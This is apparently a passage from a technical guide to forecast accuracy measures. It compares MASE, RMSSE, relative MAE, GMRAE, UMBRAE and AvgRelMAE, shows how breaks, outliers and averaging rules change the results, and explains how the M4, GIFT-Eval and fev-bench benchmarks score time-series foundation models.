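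Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested how well accuracy predicts service. They ran 38 forecasting methods through the same stock-ordering rule for a spare-parts supplier, then replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every part was available. The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders, with a rank correlation of −0.555 between accuracy and service. They measured accuracy with a non-standard MASE that divided each absolute error by a benchmark's error on the holdout. The most accurate methods had little bias or forecast too low, while methods designed for intermittent demand forecast too high when there was no demand, which left more parts in stock. Correcting the bias of one model, Chronos-2, raised the share of filled orders from 54% to 63%. The ordering rule does not include the cost of surplus stock, so these results show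 only the benefit of forecasting high.

### Breaks, outliers and growth

Squaring makes the scale more sensitive to breaks. For the 120 months of noise with standard deviation 1, an ordinary squared difference averages 2. If the mean jumps by 10 halfway through, a squared difference that spans the jump averages $10^2+2=102$. There is one of these at lag 1 and twelve at lag 12, so the scales become

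$$\sqrt{\frac{118\times2+102}{119}}=1.69\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{96\times2+12\times102}{108}}=3.62.$$

Without the jump, the RMSSE scale would be $\sqrt{2}=1.41$ at both lags. The jump raises it by 19% at lag 1 and 156% at lag 12, compared with 7% and 87% for the MASE scale. At lag 12, the jump lowers the RMSSE of a forecaster who knows the new mean from 0.71 to 0.28, although the forecasts are no more accurate.

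The difference between the measures depends on the size of the jump:

| Jump, in standard deviations of the noise | MASE scale, lag 1 | RMSSE scale, lag 1 | MASE scale, lag 12 | RMSSE scale, lag 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.2% | +0.2% | +2.7% | +2.7% |
| 3 | +1.4% | +1.9% | +19% | +22% |
| 10 | +7% | +19% | +87% | +156% |
| 20 | +14% | +64% | +186% | +382% |

Small shifts affect the scales of MASE and RMSSE about equally, but large shifts affect the RMSSE scale much more. RMSSE averages squared differences, so a difference twice as large adds four times as much to the average.

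A single month that is 10 too high raises the RMSSE scale by 36% at lag 1 and 39% at lag 12, compared with 13% and 15% for MASE. In the lubricant series, the spike in June accounts for 59% of the squared movement but only 38% of the absolute movement. Temporary volatility has a similar effect. If the noise is five times as large during one tenth of the training period, the MASE scale rises by about 40% and the RMSSE scale by about 84%.

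Squaring the holdout errors magnifies an isolated miss more than a lasting one. If the jump of 10 comes just after the forecast origin, the one-step naive forecast misses it only once, and its RMSSE over twelve months is 2.27, compared with a MASE of 1.66. Forecasts of the old mean miss by about 10 every month, and their RMSSE of 7.1 is lower than their MASE of 8.9.

RMSSE and MASE behave almost alike on a linear trend or a random walk. On an exponentially growing series, growth inflates RMSSE less than MASE, because squaring gives more weight to recent changes, which are the largest. After 100 periods of 5% growth, the next naive forecast has an RMSSE of 3.20 and a MASE of 5.04. RMSSE grows roughly with the square root of the series' length, while MASE grows roughly in proportion to the length.

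A forecaster who wants to target the mean can avoid RMSSE's more fragile scale by dividing the root mean squared error by the MASE scale. This still favours the mean, because only the numerator determines which forecast scores best on a given series. An old jump of 10 then lowers seasonal scores only as much as it lowers MASE. The resulting metric is neither RMSSE nor MASE, so anyone who publishes it has to define it.

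### Can one forecast be best on every measure?

Kolassa (2020), in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on M4, argued that a single point forecast usually can't be best on every measure. A forecaster knows at best how likely each outcome is. A point forecast reduces that distribution to one number, and which number is best depends on the measure. Reporting several measures for the same forecasts therefore judges them against conflicting targets. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, had concluded that the evaluator should either announce the measure in advance or tell forecasters which feature of the distribution to report.

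*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* illustrates the argument with a gamma distribution that has a mean of 2 and a long right tail. The table gives the best forecast for each measure. The errors in the last two columns follow from the distribution's formula.

| Measure to minimise | Best forecast | Its MAE | Its root mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
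| Squared error | 2.00 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| Absolute error | 1.68 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| Percentage error | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.93 |

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas et al., 2021) reports a large empirical study of whether the choice of measure matters in practice. The average ranks of forecasting methods differed only slightly between the common measures, especially between measures of the same type, such as two scaled measures.

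The two results are compatible. Kolassa's result is about the best summary of a given distribution, and it holds whenever the distribution is skewed enough for its mean and median to differ. Koutsandreas and colleagues ranked methods that differ in many other ways, such as how well they capture trends and seasonality. If those differences are large, they determine the ranking under any reasonable measure. In the gamma example, forecasting the mean instead of the median raises the MAE by only 3%, so a method that is 10% better in other respects would still have the lower MAE. For the product that sells on 30% of days, the same choice raises the MAE by 40%, which can easily reverse a ranking. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences between methods are.

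Ebrahim and El-Kotory's experiment with TimesFM-3 fits this explanation. On seven of their nine processes, replacing the median with the average of the deciles changed the error by no more than 0.01. The exceptions were intermittent demand and the series with a level shift in the training data, where the error rose from 0.835 to 0.875. After a recent jump, a model may give some probability to a return to the old level, which would skew its forecast distribution and pull the mean away from the median.

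The gap between the mean and the median also grows with the horizon. For the earlier series whose logarithm is a random walk with monthly steps of around 10%, the mean is 0.5% above the median one month ahead, 6% above it after a year and 20% after three years. Two measures that rank the same method best for one-month forecasts of such a series may therefore rank different methods best three years ahead.

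## Holdout baselines and averages over many series

MASE and RMSSE compare a method's errors in the holdout with movements in the training data, so both can mislead when a series changes at the forecast origin. Measuring the benchmark's errors on the holdout avoids this problem, because both sets of errors then come from the same periods.

### Relative MAE and relative errors

*Relative MAE* is a method's MAE divided by a benchmark's MAE on the same holdout. If $e_h$ is the method's error at step $h$ and $e_h^*$ is the benchmark's, then

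$$\text{RelMAE}=\frac{|e_1|+\dots+|e_H|}{|e_1^*|+\dots+|e_H^*|}.$$

A relative MAE below 1 means the method beat the benchmark in the holdout periods, whatever happened in the training data. For the shop, the forecasts that extended the average monthly rise missed by 1.875, 0.25 and 2.625, and the naive forecasts missed by 3, 2 and 6, so the relative MAE is $4.75/11=0.43$.

Other measures divide error by error at each step and average afterwards. The three ratios for the shop are 0.625, 0.125 and 0.4375. Their arithmetic mean is the *mean relative absolute error* (MRAE), and their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is the *geometric mean relative absolute error* (GMRAE). Chen and colleagues proposed a third measure, the *unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error* (UMBRAE). It adds the method's own error to each denominator, averages the results, and converts the average back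 into a ratio:

$$b_h=\frac{|e_h|}{|e_h|+|e_h^*|},\qquad \text{UMBRAE}=\frac{\bar b}{1-\bar b}.$$

Each $b_h$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the two errors are the same size, so a method that always matches the benchmark scores 1. If both errors are zero, $b_h$ is 0.5 by definition.

| Measure | Shop, average rise extended | Lubricant sales, historical mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative MAE | 0.43 | 2.22 |
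| MRAE | 0.40 | Infinite |
| GMRAE | 0.32 | Infinite |
| UMBRAE | 0.36 | 3.15 |

The lubricant results are infinite because the naive forecast was exactly right in eight of the twelve months. GMRAE users have to leave such months out, and the remaining four give a GMRAE of 0.38. This makes the historical mean look far better than the naive forecast, although the historical mean's MAE was more than twice as high.

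UMBRAE can handle zeros, but it hides large failures because no single step can add more than 1 to the sum. Suppose a benchmark misses by 2 at each of ten steps, while a method misses by 1 at nine of them and by 100 at the other. The method's relative MAE is 5.45, but its UMBRAE is 0.66, which would be read as a third more accurate than the benchmark.

GMRAE has a similar weakness. In an example from Davydenko and Fildes, two methods' errors have the same variance, but one set is normal and the other follows a heavy-tailed $t$-distribution, with many tiny errors and a few very large ones. The GMRAE is 0.69 in favour of the heavy-tailed method. The relative MAE would be 0.80, and the ratio of root mean squared errors is exactly 1. Of the four measures in the table, only relative MAE always ranks methods on a single series in the same order as MAE.

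### Dividing one MASE by another

An evaluator who has published MASE values but no data can still recover relative MAE. On one series with one forecast origin, the training scale is the same for both methods and cancels:

$$\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{naive}}}=\frac{\text{MAE}/S_m}{\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}/S_m}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}}.$$

The lag and the age of the scale don't matter. The next table applies this to the 120 months of noise from earlier. The method forecasts the mean known at the origin, and the benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast over a twelve-month holdout.

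| Change | Method's MASE, lag 12 | Seasonal naive's MASE | Relative MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Jump of 10, five years before the origin | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Jump of 10, just after the origin | 8.86 | 8.86 | 1.00 |
| Noise doubles after the origin | 1.41 | 1.58 | 0.89 |
| Noise halves after the origin | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

The old jump no longer affects the relative MAE. A change in volatility still affects it for one season, because the seasonal naive forecast repeats values from before the change. From the second year on, the relative MAE is 0.71 again. For exponentially growing series, the same cancellation removes the effect of record length, which had made the naive forecast's MASE range from 1.30 to 10.00 for the same error.

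When a series jumps just after the forecast origin, the relative MAE of 1.00 correctly shows that the two forecasts were equally bad. The MASE of 8.86 makes it obvious that both missed by about ten times the usual noise, which the relative MAE does not show.

Relative MAE doesn't help with steep trends either. On the series that rises by 1 a month, the exact line has a relative MAE of 0.07 against the seasonal naive forecast, the same as its MASE at lag 12. For UMBRAE, Chen and colleagues recommend a benchmark roughly as accurate as the methods under test, and the same advice applies here.

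The main drawback of a holdout baseline is a less reliable denominator. On the 120-month noise series, the training scale at lag 12 has a coefficient of variation of about 0.09. For the seasonal naive forecast's MAE, the coefficient is 0.22 over a twelve-month holdout and 0.44 over three months. If the two methods' errors are independent and normal, the ratio of their MAEs has an infinite mean when the holdout has a single step, as explained earlier. The mean is finite with two or more steps, and the variance is finite only with three or more.

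In practice the two methods' errors are rarely independent, because both are scored against the same outcomes, so some of the random variation cancels in the ratio of their MAEs. On a random walk, any forecast close to the last value will have nearly the same errors as the naive forecast, so the ratio will vary less than either MAE.

Flat holdouts are a more serious problem. Suppose a price that usually moves by 2 a day stays within 0.1 of its last value throughout the holdout. A forecast that misses by 1 has a relative MAE of at least 10 but a MASE of 0.5. If the price doesn't move at all, relative MAE is undefined.

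### Averages over many series

The scale cancels only if the evaluator divides the scores separately for each series. Suppose a method and the naive forecast have the following errors on two series.

| Series | Scale | Method's MAE | Naive MAE | Method's MASE | Naive MASE | Relative MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

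The method halves the naive error on A and doubles it on B. Its mean MASE is 2 and the naive forecast's is 2.5, so the ratio of the means is 0.8. The geometric mean of the relative MAEs is $\sqrt{0.5\times2}=1$, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25. The method is therefore 20% better than the naive forecast, equally good, or 25% worse, depending on the averaging rule. The ratio of the unscaled average MAEs is $11/7=1.57$, because B has the larger MAEs.

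The ratio of mean MASEs is itself a weighted average of the relative MAEs:

$$\frac{\sum_i\text{MASE}_i}{\sum_i\text{MASE}_{\text{naive},i}}=\sum_i w_i\,\text{RelMAE}_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\text{MASE}_{\text{naive},i}}{\sum_j\text{MASE}_{\text{naive},j}}.$$

Series A has a weight of 0.8 and B has 0.2. The weights come from the naive forecast's MASE, which earlier served as a diagnostic for change. Series that became harder to forecast after the origin therefore count for more than series that became calmer.

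A few series with breaks can outweigh many ordinary ones when MASE is averaged. For example, the mean forecast can be compared with the seasonal naive forecast on 100 copies of the noise series, ten of which jump by 10 just after the origin. The naive forecast's MASE is 1 on the 90 unchanged series and 8.86 on the other ten, so those ten have almost half the total weight in the ratio of mean MASEs. The mean forecast's relative MAE is 0.71 on the unchanged series and 1.00 on the ten that jump. The ratio of mean MASEs is 0.85, while the geometric mean of the relative MAEs, which weights all series equally, is 0.73.

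Giving the broken series extra weight may be reasonable if a large miss is costly and the evaluator wants the total to reflect that. The extra weight is harder to defend when it comes from something unrelated to cost, such as a long record of exponential growth or long-horizon errors scaled at lag 1.

### Average relative MAE

Davydenko and Fildes raised two objections to averaging MASE over series, and the first is that it overrates the benchmark. They treat each series' MASE as the ratio of a method's MAE to the benchmark's training MAE, and show that the overall MASE is the arithmetic mean of these ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts. If a method's MAE is half the benchmark's on one series and double on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25 when both series have the same number of forecasts. The doubling raises the ratio by 1, while the halving lowers it by only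 0.5.

The arithmetic mean is flawed because its result depends on which method is the benchmark. With the relative MAEs of 0.5 and 2 from the example, it is 1.25 either way, so whichever method is not the benchmark appears to be 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Davydenko and Fildes take this argument from a 1986 article by Philip Fleming and John Wallace on summarising benchmark results.

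The criticism applies to anyone who takes an average MASE above 1 to mean that the naive forecast was more accurate. It is weaker when an evaluator compares the mean MASEs of two methods, because swapping the methods only changes the ratio of the means from, say, 0.8 to $1/0.8=1.25$, and the same method still wins. The problem with that comparison is how the mean weights the series.

The second criticism is that small denominators create outliers. Nearly constant series and short series are both prone to this. Trimming the outliers is an imperfect fix because scaled errors have a long tail on only one side, so trimming shifts their average.

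Their alternative, the *average relative MAE* (AvgRelMAE), is a weighted geometric mean. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, set out the steps. For each series $i$, the evaluator divides the method's holdout MAE by the benchmark's to get $r_i$, takes the logarithm, and weights it by the number of forecasts $n_i$:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i\ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right).$$

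If series A has a relative MAE of 0.5 over twelve forecasts and series B has one of 2 over four, AvgRelMAE is $0.5^{12/16}\times2^{4/16}=0.71$. The logarithms of the relative MAEs are distributed fairly symmetrically, so the evaluator can drop the highest and lowest 5% without much bias, then test whether the mean of the rest differs from zero. With only one forecast per series, AvgRelMAE is identical to GMRAE and has the same bias when errors are heavy-tailed. In experiments, this bias became negligible once each series had more than four or five forecasts.

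They tested the measure on the managers' adjustments described earlier, using the statistical forecast before adjustment as the benchmark. In the table, each figure for MASE and the MAD/mean ratio is the average after adjustment divided by the average before it.

| Measure | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASE | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| MAD/mean ratio | 1.14 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
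| GMRAE | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| AvgRelMAE | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE, 5% trimmed | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The adjustments reduced the MAE by 10% on average, as measured by AvgRelMAE, and even the upward ones helped a little. Likewise, 57% of all adjustments and 53% of the upward ones brought the forecast closer to actual demand.

Trimming hardly changes AvgRelMAE, but it reverses the result for the MAD/mean ratio, which the adjustments raise from 0.36 to 0.37 without trimming and lower from 0.33 to 0.31 with it. This is good evidence that AvgRelMAE is stable. The case against MASE is weaker, because the adjustments also improve accuracy overall when measured by MASE, by 6% instead of the 10% measured by AvgRelMAE, and it is impossible to tell from the data which figure is right. The data also come from a single company whose products rarely had months without demand.

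Chen and colleagues object that a geometric mean has outliers of its own. The logarithm of a ratio has no lower limit, so a single error close to zero can dominate GMRAE. AvgRelMAE is less exposed, since a whole MAE is seldom close to zero, but it can be on a nearly constant series. Suppose a method is 20% worse than the benchmark on nine series and almost perfect on a tenth, with a relative MAE of 0.001. The geometric mean is

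$$\left(1.2^9\times0.001\right)^{1/10}=0.59,$$

which suggests that the method is 41% better, although it lost on nine series out of ten. The arithmetic mean is 1.08. A relative MAE of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever happened elsewhere. Trimming 5% would not help here, because 5% of ten series is less than one.

### The M4 competition

The M4 competition ranked methods by the *overall weighted average* (OWA), which combines MASE with sMAPE. Häußer (2026), in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, gives the formula for method $j$ as

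$$\text{OWA}_j=\frac12\left(\frac{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_j}{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\overline{\text{MASE}}_j}{\overline{\text{MASE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right),$$

where the bars denote means over all series. Naive2 is a naive forecast that allows for seasonality: it repeats the last seasonally adjusted value and then puts the seasonal pattern back.

OWA averages MASE across series before dividing by the benchmark's average, so the training scales don't cancel, and series with a high MASE count for more. In M4 these were mainly the yearly series, partly because of their lag and horizon. Cardt, for example, had a MASE of 3.09 on yearly data and 0.93 on monthly data. The roughly 23,000 yearly series added about 71,000 to Cardt's summed MASE, while the 48,000 monthly series added only about 45,000.

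One bad forecast can also move a mean over thousands of series. Häußer forecast 2,400 monthly M4 series with 30 copies of the same neural network that differed only in their random starting values. The worst copy had a mean MASE of 0.907, while the others were between 0.878 and 0.894. Its MASE on one series was 60.4, which alone added $60.4/2{,}400=0.025$ to its mean, twice the gap between the best and the thirtieth-best of the 1,320 network settings he had compared on the same 2,400 series. The copy's mean sMAPE was among the lowest of the 30, since sMAPE cannot exceed 200% on any series.

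Ebrahim and El-Kotory report a similar effect on recent American economic data. TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement too far on a few series, and those series raised its mean MASE.

### Benchmarks for foundation models

Time-series foundation models are pretrained on large collections of data and can forecast a new series without further training. Their developers compare them on public benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks now divide a model's score on each dataset by the seasonal naive forecast's score, then take the geometric mean of the ratios.

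In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) assembled 144,000 series from 23 datasets and divided them into 97 configurations, each a combination of dataset, frequency and horizon. They originally measured point forecasts by MAPE and forecast distributions by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), both relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The two relative scores could differ a lot. On data about nature, the automatic Theta method's MAPE was 5.15 times the seasonal naive forecast's, but its CRPS was only 1.03 times the seasonal naive forecast's.

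GIFT-Eval has since replaced MAPE with MASE. According to *t0* (2026), a paper on a newer forecasting model, the benchmark now divides a model's MASE in each of its 97 configurations by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE in the same configuration, then takes the geometric mean of the ratios.

*fev-bench* applies nearly the same rule to 100 tasks. It limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and subtracts the geometric mean from 1 to get a *skill score*, the average reduction in error. It also reports a *win rate*, the chance that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. The two can rank models differently. By MASE, FlowState had a higher win rate than TabPFN-TS (70.5% against 63.9%) but a lower skill score (27.8% against 29.8%).

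| Benchmark | Metric | Lag | Averaging rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M4 | sMAPE and MASE | Seasonal; 1 for yearly, weekly and daily data | Mean over all series, divided by Naive2's mean |
| GIFT-Eval | MASE and CRPS | Seasonal | Ratio to seasonal naive in each configuration, then geometric mean |
| *GIFT-Eval-CTX* | MASE | GluonTS defaults | Ratio of mean MASEs in each of 78 groups, then geometric mean |
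| *fev-bench* | MASE and a scaled quantile loss | Seasonal | Ratio of mean MASEs in each task, limited to 0.01–100, then geometric mean |
| *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* | MASE | 12 monthly, 4 weekly, 7 daily | Ratio of summed MASEs in each dataset, then geometric mean |

The last three rules in the table are hybrids that divide one average MASE by another within each dataset and take the geometric mean across datasets. A series that became harder after the origin therefore still gains weight within its dataset, but no dataset can dominate in that way. In the earlier example, the method would score 0.8 and beat the naive forecast if series A and B belonged to the same dataset, but it would score 1.0 if they belonged to different datasets.

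The grouping also determines how much each series counts. In GIFT-Eval, the 48,000 monthly M4 series form a single configuration, while the benchmark's 22 series of ten-second data form several and therefore have more influence on the result.

Averaging rules can differ within one paper. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses the geometric mean of ratios on GIFT-Eval, but on a collection of older competition data it averages MASE over four datasets, weighting each by its size, which gives nearly all the weight to M4.

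*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) does not use the training scale. For point forecasts, it divides each method's WAPE on a task by that of the last-value naive forecast, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks. Both WAPEs have the same holdout total as their denominator, so it cancels and leaves the relative MAE, pooled over all the task's errors. If a task includes several series, those with the largest values dominate, as they did in the ratio of 1.57 for series A and B.

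*Impermanent* (2026), a live benchmark that scores forecasts as new data arrive, reports the median of the baseline-scaled MASE values and each model's average rank. A few extreme scores can't dominate either measure, but a model that fails badly on a tenth of the series may lose very little on both.

Benchmarks handle nearly constant series in several ways:

- *fev-bench*'s developers checked that no task has a training scale close to zero. The limits on its ratios provide further protection. In the example with nine relative MAEs of 1.2 and one of 0.001, a floor of 0.01 would raise the geometric mean from 0.59 to 0.74. With 100 tasks, replacing a ratio of 1 with the floor value lowers the result by only 4.5%.
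- BOOM, a benchmark of software-monitoring data introduced in *This Time is Different*, adds 0.00001 to each score before taking the geometric mean, because constant stretches can produce errors of exactly zero. It reports nearly constant series in a separate table. The separate table matters, because such a small constant offers little protection: in the same example, with a zero in place of 0.001, the geometric mean would be 0.37.
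- Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, screen the data before any scoring. They flag a series if its five most common values make up most of the observations, or if its values show too little variety by a measure of entropy. People then decide whether to keep it.
- Zhang and colleagues leave MASE undefined when the scale is zero and record these cases separately.

The choice of test data can matter as much as the averaging rule. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* tests whether models can use information about the future, so it keeps only the periods that leading models forecast poorly from past values alone, with an MAE above a set fraction of the range of the future values. This probably overrepresents periods in which a series changed after the origin, and those periods also gain weight when the benchmark averages MASE within each group. The filter may also let in some nearly flat periods, because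 even a small error is a large fraction of a small range. TimesFM-3, the best model without extra information, scored 0.780, which isn't comparable with a score on the full GIFT-Eval because the test periods were chosen to be difficult.

The leading models are also close enough for such choices to matter. In *fev-bench*'s results, TiRex had a slightly higher win rate by MASE than TimesFM-2.5, 77.0% against 76.1%, but a slightly lower skill score, 30.0% against 30.2%. To test whether such gaps are meaningful, the benchmark's developers recalculated the quantile-loss comparisons on 1,000 random samples of 100 tasks, with repeats allowed. They found a clear lead for Chronos-2 but no clear winner between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. Newer models have since moved ahead. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 as the top five of 29 methods.
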